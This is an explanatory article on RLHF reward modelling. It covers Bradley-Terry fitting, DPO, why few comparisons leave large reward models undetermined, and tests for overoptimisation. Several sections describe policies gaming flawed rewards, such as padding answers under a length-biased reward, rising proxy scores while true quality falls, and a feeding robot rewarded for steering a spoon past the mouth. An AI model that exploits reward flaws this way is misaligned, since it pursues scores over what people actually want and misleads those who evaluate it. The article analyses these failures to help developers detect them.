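# Reward models trained on few human preferences, and joint training of reward and policy with demonstrations

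## How reward models, preferences and demonstrations are used in training

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour. Developers use it when they can't write a formula for what they want, such as a helpful answer or a convincing backflip. The method became widely known through ChatGPT and is still one part of turning a raw language model into an assistant. It uses two kinds of human data, preferences and demonstrations, and most versions involve two neural networks, one that acts and one that scores the actions.

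*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) illustrates demonstrations and preferences with a single prompt, in which a student asks a chatbot how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. An expert writes a good reply, advising the student to acknowledge the delay politely, give a reasonable explanation and promise a new date. The prompt and this reply together form a demonstration, an example of good behaviour for the system to learn from. A second record contains the polite reply, a curt one ("Just say you were busy and didn't have time") and a person's preference for the polite one. This is a comparison, and preference data is a collection of comparisons. A comparison carries less information than a demonstration because it shows only which of two answers was preferred, not how good either one is. In practice both answers usually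 come from the model itself, so both may be poor.

The policy is the model being trained, in this case the chatbot, and it defines a probability distribution over responses. Given the student's question, it assigns a probability to the polite reply, the curt one and every other possible string of text. The reward model is a separate network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs one number, which should reflect how much people would value that response. Developers usually make it from a copy of the language model, with a new final layer that produces a score instead of a next word.

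Demonstrations are harder to collect than comparisons because someone has to be able to produce the behaviour, and for some tasks nobody can. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used comparisons to train simulated robots with many joints and very unhuman bodies, because a person can watch and judge such robots but can hardly steer them.

### Text and robot movement as sequences of actions

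The vocabulary of RLHF comes from control problems and applies to language models with little adjustment. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) works through a standard teaching example, a cart on a track with a pole balanced on top. The state consists of the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and rate of rotation. The action is a push to the left or right. Physics then determines the next state, and the full sequence of states and actions is called a trajectory. The policy receives a reward of 1 for every step on which the pole stays within 12 degrees of upright and the cart stays on the track.

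*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) describes text generation in terms of states and actions. The state is the text so far, such as "The color of the sky", and the action is the next token (a word or a piece of one), such as "is". Adding that token gives the new state, "The color of the sky is", and one more action gives "The color of the sky is blue". There is no need to learn how actions change the state, because each action always adds its token to the end of the text. The probability of a complete response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

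The pole-balancing task comes with a reward, but the text example doesn't, because no rule assigns points to a tactful email. No rule assigns points to a backflip either, so Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of video clips of a simulated robot, each one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. About an hour of this feedback was enough to teach the robot a backflip. The researchers scored each clip by adding up the predicted rewards of its steps, so the same mathematics applies to a clip of movement and a paragraph of text.

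Training language models and training robots still differ in ways that affect how well results transfer between them. A language model usually receives one reward for a whole response, and that response does not affect which prompt comes next. A robot's early mistake, however, changes every state that follows. Language models also start from extensive pretraining, whereas a control policy often starts from random behaviour.

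### The staged pipeline

The usual method has three stages, each done once and in order. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI used it to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, the direct predecessor of ChatGPT, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). About 40 contractors supplied the human data.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes first. The contractors' demonstrations covered about 13,000 prompts, and training adjusts the policy π to make the demonstrated responses as probable as possible:

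maximise the average of log π(y | x) over demonstrations (x, y)

Here x is a prompt and y is the response to it. The probability of a response is a product over its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum, and training raises the probability of each demonstrated token given the text before it. In robotics the same procedure is called behaviour cloning. Ouyang and colleagues found that after one pass through the data, the model had begun to overfit, as measured by how well it predicted demonstrations outside the training set. Yet people's ratings of its answers kept improving with further passes, and the team made 16, which suggests that the likelihood of expert text is only a loose guide to what people value.

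The second stage fits the reward model. The contractors ranked between four and nine model responses to a prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 comparisons. The reward-model dataset had about 33,000 prompts. Turning these choices into scores requires an assumption about how the two relate, and nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

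The function σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose the reward model gives the polite email 2.0 and the curt one 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and σ(1.5) is about 0.82, so the model predicts that a person will choose the polite email 82% of the time. Equal scores would give 50%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other. The predictions have to allow for disagreement, since Ouyang's contractors agreed with one another on only about 73% of comparisons.

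Training then minimises the Bradley-Terry loss:

average of −log σ(r(preferred) − r(other)) over comparisons

The loss on this pair is 0.20 if the person chose the polite email and 1.70 if they chose the curt one. In the second case, the update raises the curt email's score and lowers the polite one's. The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so adding 10 to both, or any other amount that depends only on the prompt, does not change the loss. The zero point of a reward is therefore arbitrary. Ouyang and colleagues set it by shifting the scores so that the demonstrations averaged zero.

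In the third stage, reinforcement learning, the policy writes responses to a further set of prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT, with no human labels), the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. The usual algorithm has been proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which keeps each update small. The objective is:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

E is the average over prompts and over responses that the policy itself writes. The second term, the KL penalty, penalizes the policy for moving away from a reference policy π_ref, normally the SFT model. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over the policy's own responses, and it is zero when the two policies are identical. The coefficient β sets how strong the penalty is. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two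 reasons for the penalty. A reward model is accurate only near the kind of responses it was trained on, and a policy without the penalty may collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

Others copied the recipe because of its results. Contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

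Developers seldom run the stages only once. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes RLHF in production as a continuing process in which teams keep updating the preference data and the reward model. Ouyang and colleagues had already noted that developers can repeat the second and third stages with comparisons of the newest policy's responses, although most of their own comparisons used responses from the SFT models. RLHF is also a smaller part of training than it once was, and reward models matter most for qualities that no program can check. According to Lambert, current practice adds reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks, for example, whether a mathematical answer is correct.

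### The best policy for a given reward

The third objective has an exact solution. For a given reward, the best possible policy is

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

so each response keeps its reference probability, multiplied by an exponential of its reward. Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Going back to the emails, suppose that only the two replies are possible and that the SFT model writes the polite one 20% of the time. With rewards of 2.0 and 0.5 as before, the best policy depends heavily on β:

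| β | Probability of the polite email |
|---|---|
| 2 | 35% |
| 1 | 53% |
| 0.5 | 83% |
| 0.1 | over 99.99% |

A high β keeps the policy close to its original behaviour, while a low β makes it depend almost entirely on the reward. The same exponential applies to the reward model's mistakes. If the reward model had scored the two emails the wrong way round, a β of 0.1 would have almost eliminated the polite reply. An inaccurate reward model therefore does more damage the harder the policy is optimised against it.

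Nobody can compute the solution directly for real text, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. PPO approximates it by sampling.

Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the formula to express the reward as β · log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses only differences between rewards, so that term cancels, leaving a loss in which the policy is the only unknown. Their method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the policy on a fixed set of comparisons with no separate reward model and no sampling during training. It is in regular use. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), for example, describes the open models Tülu 3 and OLMo 3 as going through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. However, Zeng and colleagues point out that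 the DPO loss has solutions that the original problem does not have, including policies that give probability to responses about which the comparisons hold no information.

### Whether demonstrations should reach the reward model

In the staged pipeline, demonstrations are used to train the SFT model, which is both the starting point for reinforcement learning and the reference for the KL penalty. Comparisons are used to train the reward model. Demonstrations can also affect the reward model somewhat, since Ouyang and colleagues started theirs from the SFT model's weights and used the demonstrations to set its zero point. But the Bradley-Terry loss includes no demonstrations, so it would not penalize a reward model for scoring the expert's polite email below some strange text that the policy produces later.

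Training the reward model on comparisons alone seems to waste the demonstrations. An expert who writes a polite reply has in effect chosen it over everything else they might have written, and that choice is evidence about what people value. Inferring a reward function from such behaviour is an established problem called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024) apply IRL to RLHF in *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment*. Their method, Alignment with Integrated Human Feedback (AIHF), fits the reward to demonstrations and comparisons together while the policy is still training. They expect this to produce a more accurate reward than comparisons alone would, and therefore a better policy.

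Joint training with demonstrations changes the pipeline in two ways, which makes it harder to tell whether adding the demonstrations helps. It pools preferences and demonstrations, so the reward model learns from more data. It also alternates updates to the reward model and the policy, so the reward model keeps changing in response to what the policy currently does.

A developer can alternate between training the reward model and the policy, pool demonstrations with comparisons, or do both. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues alternated without using demonstrations. While the policy produced new clips, people compared them and the reward model learned from their answers. They found that collecting feedback during training kept the policy from exploiting weaknesses in the reward. To pool without alternating, a developer can pair each demonstration with a response from the existing model, label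 the demonstration as preferred, add these pairs to the ordinary comparisons, and fit the reward model once before reinforcement learning begins. Zeng and colleagues prepared the data for one of their reward models this way.

Labelling demonstrations as winners predates its use in language models. According to the survey *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019), Ibarz and colleagues added demonstrations to Christiano's method in 2018, assuming that a human trajectory is always better than the agent's. This is reasonable early in training but becomes doubtful once the policy is as good as the demonstrators, because the policy is then penalised for behaviour that people might like just as much.

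Pooling is much easier to add to a working staged pipeline than alternation. Pooling adds one more set of pairs to the second stage, while alternation requires sampling from the policy and updating the reward model throughout the third. Li and colleagues warn that joint training may take significantly more computation. If most of the benefit comes from the extra data, pooling alone would capture most of it. Comparing full joint training with the ordinary pipeline doesn't show whether the extra data or the alternation produced the benefit.

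## Why few comparisons leave a large reward model undetermined

Adding demonstrations to a reward model's training data helps only if comparisons alone leave something out. One reason to expect that they do is that developers usually have few comparisons relative to the model's size. Li and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter reward model on as few as 5,000 comparisons, or 280,000 parameters per comparison. Their largest experiment used a 7-billion-parameter reward model and 61,100 comparisons, or about 115,000 parameters per comparison.

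Each comparison also carries at most one bit of information, so 5,000 comparisons contain at most 625 bytes about what people prefer, roughly the size of a short paragraph of plain text.

A reward model is overparameterised when it has more adjustable parameters than the data can determine. Many different parameter settings then fit the comparisons equally well, and they may give very different scores to answers that nobody has compared. Overparameterised networks still often work well. A high ratio of parameters to comparisons is therefore a reason to look for errors, but it doesn't prove that they exist.

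### Different rewards that fit the same comparisons

A reward with only two weights is enough to show the problem. Suppose that the reward of an answer is

r = a · quality + b · length

and that quality and length always rise together in the dataset. In every pair, one answer is both one unit better and one unit longer than the other, and people choose it 88% of the time. Weights of (2, 0) give that answer a lead of 2 points because of its quality. Weights of (0, 2) give it the same lead because of its length. The Bradley-Terry model turns a lead of 2 into a probability of 88%, so both settings fit the data perfectly, as does any other pair of weights that adds up to 2. Statisticians call this non-identifiability.

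The settings differ once the policy writes something unlike the answers in the dataset. The table shows how each setting scores an answer that is one unit worse and three units longer than the alternative.

| Weights (quality, length) | Lead on the training pairs | Lead of the worse, longer answer | Predicted chance that a person chooses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 2 | −2 | 12% |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 2 | 88% |
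| (0, 2) | 2 | 6 | 99.8% |

A policy trained on the last of these rewards would learn to pad its answers, even though the reward model ranked every comparison correctly.

A training procedure's tendency to reach one solution among many equally good ones is called its implicit bias. If both weights start at zero, every update changes them by the same amount, because quality and length differ by the same amount in every pair. Training therefore ends at (1, 1), and adding a penalty on large weights gives the same result. With these weights, the model still scores the worse, longer answer above the better one.

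*Learning from Failures* (2025) describes the same difficulty for real language models, with a linear reward on top of a network's internal features. It calls it a long-standing challenge that many reward vectors can explain one set of preferences. More data of the usual kind doesn't necessarily remove this ambiguity. *FLoRA* (2025), a paper on teaching robots from preferences, cites experiments in which irrelevant features and more complex models led to the wrong reward even with thousands of comparisons. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) finds that a reward model trained on Skywork-Reward-Preference, a widely used public dataset, learned to exploit surface cues. Those cues did predict the chosen answer in the dataset, so using them lowered the training loss. The paper's proposed correction is to estimate how giving more weight to each training pair would change the model's errors on a separate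 benchmark, and then retrain the model with the pairs reweighted accordingly.

In the example with two weights, a single well-chosen comparison would greatly help distinguish (2, 0) from (0, 2). If a person chooses the better, shorter answer over the worse, longer one, the loss on that comparison is 0.13 under weights of (2, 0) and 6.0 under (0, 2). But such pairs may be rare. If the better answer is the shorter one in only one pair out of 10,000, a random sample of 5,000 comparisons has a 61% chance of containing no such pair, compared with 0.2% for a sample of 61,100. A small dataset can therefore fail to distinguish the two sets of weights when a larger one from the same source would.

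Developers can also look for informative pairs on purpose. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, suggest asking people about the pairs whose differences are least like those already in the dataset. Demonstrations might provide similar information without anyone planning it. If experts write good, short answers while the policy writes poor, long ones, the contrast between them provides the information that the comparisons lack. But if the experts' good answers are also long, the demonstrations leave the question open.

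Some ambiguity, such as the reward's arbitrary zero point, does not affect the best policy. Adding a constant to the rewards of all responses to a prompt multiplies their weights by the same factor, which cancels when we divide by Z(x).

Comparisons of robot clips leave more room for error. A reward model can shift reward from one step of a clip to another without changing the loss, as long as the clip's total reward stays the same. This may matter a lot, because a policy could learn to repeat a step that receives too much reward.

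### Rewards that grow without limit

The example above assumed that people chose the better answer 88% of the time. If the reward model ranks every pair in its training data correctly, the data is perfectly separable, and doubling all the rewards makes every prediction more confident and lowers the loss. The loss on a pair is 0.13 when the preferred answer leads by 2, 0.018 when it leads by 4 and 0.0003 when it leads by 8. The loss never reaches zero, so no finite reward is best, and the scores keep growing as long as training continues. A network with far more parameters than comparisons can often match the label on every training pair, including mislabelled ones.

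*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) gives an example with three options whose true rewards are 1, 0 and 0. People compare options 1 and 2 a thousand times, but they compare options 1 and 3 only once. Under the Bradley-Terry model, option 1 wins each comparison with a probability of 73%. It will win about 731 of the thousand against option 2, so the best-fitting difference in reward is log(731/269), or 1.0, which is correct. With only one comparison between options 1 and 3, the best-fitting difference is infinite, in favor of whichever option wins. Option 3 wins with a probability of 27%, and a policy trained hard enough on the fitted reward will then always choose it, even though its true reward is 0.

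A general version of this result also holds. For any number n of comparisons above 500, there is a problem with three options in which, with a probability of at least 9%, the fitted reward's loss on new comparisons is arbitrarily far above the minimum. In the construction, each comparison has a 1 in n chance of showing the rare pair, so the pair appears exactly once about 37% of the time. The wrong option wins 27% of those times, which gives about 10%. A larger dataset doesn't help, because the construction makes the pair rarer as n grows. If the problem stays fixed while the dataset grows, the fitted rewards do converge to the true ones. The theorem therefore describes cases where the number of things to learn grows with the amount of data, which is plausibly true of large reward models.

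Almost all response pairs in preference data for language models appear rarely. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) contrasts this data with the public chatbot arena, where visitors compare the answers of competing models. The arena data it describes covers 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 per model. In reward modelling, people typically compare each response only once, so N responses give N/2 comparisons. Estimating N separate scores from random comparisons takes at least on the order of N log N comparisons. Fitting an independent score for each response would therefore be useless, because the score difference in every compared pair would go to plus or minus infinity.

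A neural network avoids this because it computes all its scores from shared features. What it learns from one polite email affects the score of every other polite email, including ones nobody has compared. Developers can also prevent infinite rewards by training on targets slightly below certainty. *Command A* (2025), a technical report on a language model from the company Cohere, used a target probability of 0.999 instead of 1 for its most reliable comparisons. The training loss is then lowest when the two rewards differ by log(0.999/0.001), about 6.9.

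The scale of the rewards matters because the best policy depends on exp(r/β), where β is the coefficient of the KL penalty. Multiplying every reward by four has the same effect as dividing β by four. Training the reward model for longer can increase the scale of its rewards and so weaken the penalty, even if β stays the same. The scale makes no difference for some uses, such as when a system writes sixteen answers and returns the one with the highest score, because only the order of the scores counts. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to preserve the correct order for this kind of selection.

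### Overfitting after one epoch

Ouyang and colleagues observed while building InstructGPT that a reward model's loss on new comparisons could start to rise after a single epoch (one pass through the training data). Training for one epoch became standard practice.

Zhu and colleagues (2024) reproduced this in language models with 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. They needed to know the true reward, so they used scores from an existing reward model with 6 billion parameters instead of human judgments. They then applied the Bradley-Terry model to these scores to generate preference labels for a public set of conversations. All three smaller models began to overfit after one or two epochs. Because the labels followed the Bradley-Terry model by construction, a wrong assumption about how people choose cannot explain this overfitting.

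They use the earlier example with three options to explain why a short training run works. If all rewards start out equal, then after one step of training each option's reward is proportional to its wins minus its losses. Suppose that the single comparison with option 3 went the wrong way. Option 1 has 731 wins and 270 losses, for a balance of +461. Option 2 has −462, and option 3, with its one win, has +1. Option 1 therefore correctly gets the highest reward. Continuing to train until the loss is as low as possible would instead put option 3 infinitely far ahead.

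Stopping training early favours options that people have compared often. This limits the reward given to an option that won by luck, but it also limits the reward given to an excellent answer that appears in only one comparison. In the example, early stopping places option 3 well above option 2 even though their true rewards are equal.

Recent evidence on the one-epoch rule is mixed. *Command A* reports that reward models memorise their data heavily and that performance collapses in a second epoch. Its reward model trained for one epoch on about 4 million lower-quality comparisons before moving on to about 350,000 better ones. However, eight of the eighteen best models on *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, had trained for two epochs, and the extra epoch did not in itself harm the systems that used them.

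The two findings may partly reflect different measures. If a reward model ranks a new pair wrongly with a reward difference of 2, the loss on that pair is 2.1. If further training raises the difference to 10, the loss rises to 10, but the pair still counts as one ranking error. A few such mistakes can raise the average loss while the share of correctly ranked pairs stays the same or improves. High loss caused by overconfidence matters more for reinforcement learning, where the size of the differences affects the policy, than for choosing the best of several answers. A developer should therefore decide when to stop training by checking held-out comparisons rather than by counting epochs.

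A short training run also learns some distinctions much better than others. *When Distance Distracts* (2025) splits the size of each Bradley-Terry update into two factors. The prediction error is one of them, and it makes sense for a model to learn more from pairs that it gets wrong. The other is how far apart the two responses are in the network's internal representation. For the final layer the update is proportional to

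(1 − σ(r(preferred) − r(other))) · (h(preferred) − h(other))

where h is the list of numbers that the network computes for a response before scoring it. A refusal and a harmful answer look very different to the network, so h differs greatly and the update is large. Two solutions to a mathematics problem may differ only in one faulty step, so h barely differs and the update is small, even if the model has ranked them wrongly. The pairs that are hardest to tell apart receive the least training, and stopping after one epoch leaves little time to make up for it.

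### Why parameter count is a crude measure

Pretraining gives a reward model made from a language model features that separate polite text from rude text and correct code from broken code, so the reward model mainly has to learn which of these features people value. Zhu and colleagues (2023) analyze the extreme case in their theory, holding the pretrained network fixed and fitting only the final layer.

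Fitting only the final layer of the 1.4-billion-parameter model means choosing 2,048 weights, so 5,000 comparisons provide more than two for each weight, whereas the whole network has 280,000 parameters for each comparison. The 7-billion-parameter model has 4,096 weights in its final layer, and 61,100 comparisons provide about fifteen for each. In practice, developers usually train the whole network, but a brief run at a low learning rate moves most weights only slightly. What matters is therefore the effective dimension, the number of independent ways the reward can change given the features and the training procedure. It lies between the size of the final layer and the size of the whole network, and nobody can determine it from the model's specifications alone.

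In *Limited Preference Data?*, Tao, Du and Li (2025) started from 1,000 human comparisons. They used a fixed language model with 8 billion parameters to turn each response into a list of numbers, and trained a small network to score those lists. To get more training data, they made slightly altered copies of the lists and assumed that each copy kept the ranking of its original. This worked better than training a full-sized reward model on extra comparisons that language models had written and labelled. The result shows that 1,000 human comparisons can be enough to start from, but it doesn't prove that training fewer parameters is better, because the two approaches also differed in their data.

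By contrast, Li and colleagues used a small reward network in their experiments with Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. It has two hidden layers of 64 units and about 5,200 parameters in total. They report using 20,000 preferences, almost four per parameter, yet the staged pipeline failed to improve on its starting policy. If each preference is a comparison between two trajectories, a shortage of comparisons relative to parameters can't explain this failure.

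However, the paper never defines the unit. It describes the underlying data as 30,000 "samples" from each saved version of a policy, and a sample could be a single time step. A full Hopper trajectory lasts 1,000 steps, so 20,000 steps would be only about twenty trajectories, and the shortage would be real. Poor coverage is a possible cause under both readings, because the comparisons included only low- and medium-quality behaviour.

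### What the error bounds promise

A finite-sample guarantee limits how far an estimate can be from the truth given a certain amount of data. For linear rewards on fixed features, Zhu and colleagues (2023) prove that with a probability of at least 1 − δ,

‖θ̂ − θ*‖_Σ ≤ C · √((d + log(1/δ)) / n)

Here θ̂ is the fitted list of weights, θ* is the true list, d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons. C grows quickly with the range of possible rewards, because people choose almost unanimously when two rewards differ greatly, so their choices reveal little about the size of the difference. The bound is proportional to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many comparisons.

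The subscript Σ limits the guarantee because it means that the error is measured on the dataset's own comparisons. This error is the root mean square, over all pairs in the dataset, of the error in the predicted difference between the two rewards. In the example with quality and length, the weights (0, 2) have zero error by this measure even if the true weights are (2, 0). The guarantee then holds, but the reward model still overrates the worse, longer answer by 8 points.

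A good policy therefore also needs coverage. Zhu and colleagues construct a case with four options in which always choosing the highest fitted reward loses at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons there are. They also give a more cautious method that gives lower scores to responses unlike those in the data. The gap between its policy and the best one shrinks in proportion to √(d/n) times a factor that is small when the comparisons cover what the best policy would do. In general, no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (2024) finds the same √(d/n) dependence for RLHF with a linear reward. The coverage factor is one theoretical reason to be interested in demonstrations, because good demonstrations sample roughly the behaviour that the comparisons need to cover.

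Moving beyond linear rewards makes the guarantees either much weaker or more demanding. *Beyond RLHF* (2025) gives a classical bound for any finite set of candidate models that includes the true one. With a probability of at least 1 − δ,

average squared error in the preference probabilities ≤ 4 · ln(number of candidates / δ) / n

Suppose a developer has 5,000 comparisons and wants 95% confidence that the typical error is no more than 10 percentage points (a squared error of 0.01). The bound guarantees this only if there are no more than about 13,000 candidates. A network with 1.4 billion parameters, each stored in 16 bits, has 2 to the power of 22.4 billion possible settings. With that many candidates, the bound on the squared error is about 12 million, even though the squared error can't exceed 1. Real reward models do far better than this, which again suggests that training explores only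 a tiny part of what the network could represent.

Sun and colleagues analyse a neural network that scores fixed features, which is closer to practice. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, their bound shrinks as

n^(−k / (k + d))

where k is larger for smoother reward functions and d is again the number of features. If k is 4 and d is 2,048, collecting ten times as many comparisons reduces this term by less than half a percent. The theorem shows that the method eventually works, but it offers practical reassurance only when d is small.

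The same analysis suggests that people should compare responses of similar quality, as Sun and colleagues conclude. An error of one percentage point in the predicted probability corresponds to an error of 0.04 in the reward difference when people are evenly split, but to an error of about 1 when 99% of them agree. Close pairs are therefore better for learning the size of the difference. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) seems to favor clear preferences instead, because its bounds become tighter when preferences are clearer. However, it measures whether the policy chooses the right action, which can happen even when the estimated rewards are inaccurate. Clear preferences help with this because they make it easier to learn which response is better.

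Earlier bounds on the error in a nonlinear reward model's parameters included a term that remained even with unlimited data. *A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) removes that term, so the bound goes to zero as n grows. The main condition is that any small change to the parameters must alter the predicted reward difference for at least one pair in the dataset.

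An overparameterised model can't meet this condition. Each comparison gives information about one direction in parameter space, so 5,000 comparisons cover at most 5,000 directions, while a model with 1.4 billion parameters has 1.4 billion. Even the small Hopper network doesn't meet the condition. Its units output either zero or a weighted sum of their inputs, so doubling the weights going into a unit and halving those coming out leaves every reward unchanged. This ambiguity is harmless because both versions of the network compute the same function. The guarantee by Chen and colleagues is informative for a model with few free parameters and good data, but it doesn't cover large reward models in which developers train every parameter.

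### Label noise, poor coverage and a wrong preference model

A reward model can also be wrong for reasons that have little to do with its size, and these errors need different remedies. To tell the causes apart, a developer can ask what would happen if they collected many more comparisons in the same way.

More comparisons help when the sample is too small, because rare but informative pairs begin to appear. They also help with random label noise, such as a contractor's misclicks, because the mistakes tend to cancel out. The two problems make each other worse. In a small dataset with one comparison per response, no other comparison can outweigh a mislabelled pair, and a large network can memorise it. Zhu and colleagues (2024) trace the overfitting in their experiments to this kind of random variation, although they acknowledge that systematic errors may contribute.

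More of the same data doesn't fix poor coverage. If the longer answer is also the better one in every pair collected, and the collection process doesn't change, a million pairs will leave the two weights as uncertain as a thousand did. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) describes a related problem with data from ordinary use, where people write their own prompts and then judge the answers. Suppose most coding questions come from experienced programmers who like terse answers. The reward model may learn that terse answers to coding questions are good, and then give low scores to the fuller explanations that beginners need. The paper recommends deliberately varying such factors when collecting data, instead of recording whatever users happen to do.

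Finally, the Bradley-Terry model itself may be wrong. It assumes that each response has a single score, but preferences can run in a circle. Suppose that two thirds of people prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C and two thirds prefer C to A, which can happen when three equally large groups rank the answers differently. No scores can put A above B, B above C and C above A. If each pair is compared equally often, the best fit gives all three the same score and predicts an even split for every pair. *Mind the Gap* (2026) notes that no scalar reward model can fully capture such preferences, and that methods able to handle them have, in effect, given up on reward modelling. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) points out that the classical proofs that fitting recovers the true scores assume the data follows the Bradley-Terry model. Joint training wouldn't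 solve this, because it still gives every response a single score.

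## How to test a reward model before training against it

A reward model can fit its comparisons and still give high scores to bad answers, so developers should look for errors before running reinforcement learning. It makes sense to start with the tests that need the least computation. A developer can measure accuracy on held-out comparisons, then accuracy on the current policy's own outputs, and then how both change as the dataset grows. Retraining the reward model a few times shows where the copies disagree. The last test, which needs the most computation, is a short training run in which a stronger, independent judge scores the policy. All five tests are meant to predict overoptimisation, in which the policy's score from the reward model keeps rising while its true quality falls.

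### How overoptimisation depends on the reward model

Researchers had often seen overoptimisation, but most cannot afford enough human labels to measure it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first systematic measurement by replacing people with a "gold" reward model, whose scores they treated as the truth. This model had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred, and kept a tenth of the pairs for testing. They trained "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the other 90,000, then optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked the policy's gold score.

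One way of optimising was PPO without a KL penalty. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n responses and the system returns the one with the highest proxy score. Best-of-n changes no weights, but it still moves the distribution of answers away from the original policy, by a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n. This is 1.8 for 16 responses and 5.9 for 1,000. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold reward over the initial policy follows

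best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

α describes how much true reward the policy gains at first, and β describes how quickly the proxy's errors cancel that gain. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and falls back to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000 and tested it with n as high as 60,000.

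The researchers relate the two coefficients to two kinds of error. Suppose the proxy score is the sum of the true reward and independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance. A response that scores one point above average then has a true reward only half a point above average, on average, because noise accounts for the other half. Such noise reduces the gain but can't turn it into a loss. They attribute the decline mainly to responses unlike any in the proxy's training data, such as answers so long that extra length no longer correlates with quality.

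Larger proxies reached higher gold scores. In reinforcement learning, α hardly changed with the proxy's size while β fell smoothly, so a larger proxy helped by delaying the decline. The size of the policy mattered less. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early and didn't raise the gold score at any given KL divergence, although the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

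The gold model's labels contain no human mistakes, and a proxy may share some of the gold model's errors. In the 2023 version of the paper, Gao and colleagues say their design gives only a lower bound on overoptimisation, and that the underestimate probably grows as the proxy gets closer in size to the gold model.

### Accuracy on held-out comparisons

The first test measures the share of unseen comparisons that the reward model ranks correctly. The developer should split the data by prompt, because the result will be too high if comparisons from the same ranking are in both the training set and the test set.

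People disagree about which response is better, so even a perfect reward model can't match every label. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other 73% of the time. If the majority were the same size on every pair, it would be 84%, and a perfect model would match that share of the labels. If the contractors were unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, a perfect model would match only 73%. So a score of 75% on such data may be excellent, but a score near 50% is a good reason to stop.

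High accuracy is much less informative than low accuracy. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) found this in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, using three simulated robotics tasks: touching a target with a robot arm (Reacher), feeding a patient with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a patient's arm. They generated comparisons from known rewards, fitted a reward model to them and trained a policy on that model.

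| Task | Test accuracy | Success after training on the learned reward | Success after training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward gave the bad policy a higher score than the good one, so reinforcement learning was not at fault. The cause was causal confusion, in which a reward model relies on something that accompanies good behaviour but doesn't make it good. In most of the feeding data, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. The reward model learned to reward a smaller signed difference between the positions of the spoon and the mouth, instead of a smaller distance. This difference keeps falling after the spoon passes the mouth, so the policy learned to move the spoon towards the back of the patient's head.

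Tien and colleagues trained the Reacher network, which has about 10,000 parameters, on 52,326 comparisons, so a shortage of comparisons relative to parameters doesn't explain these failures. However, those comparisons are all the possible pairs of only 324 trajectories. The test pairs came from 60 other trajectories generated in the same way, so misleading patterns in the training data could also help the network predict the test preferences.

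A larger network didn't reliably help. Performance improved steadily with network size only on the feeding task, with the largest dataset, and larger networks did worse on the smallest dataset, which had 780 comparisons. The researchers also used EPIC, which measures the distance between two reward functions and ignores differences that don't affect which policy is best. The larger of two networks was closer to the true reward on the training data (0.210 against 0.233) but further from it on the states that the trained policy visited (0.707 against 0.598).

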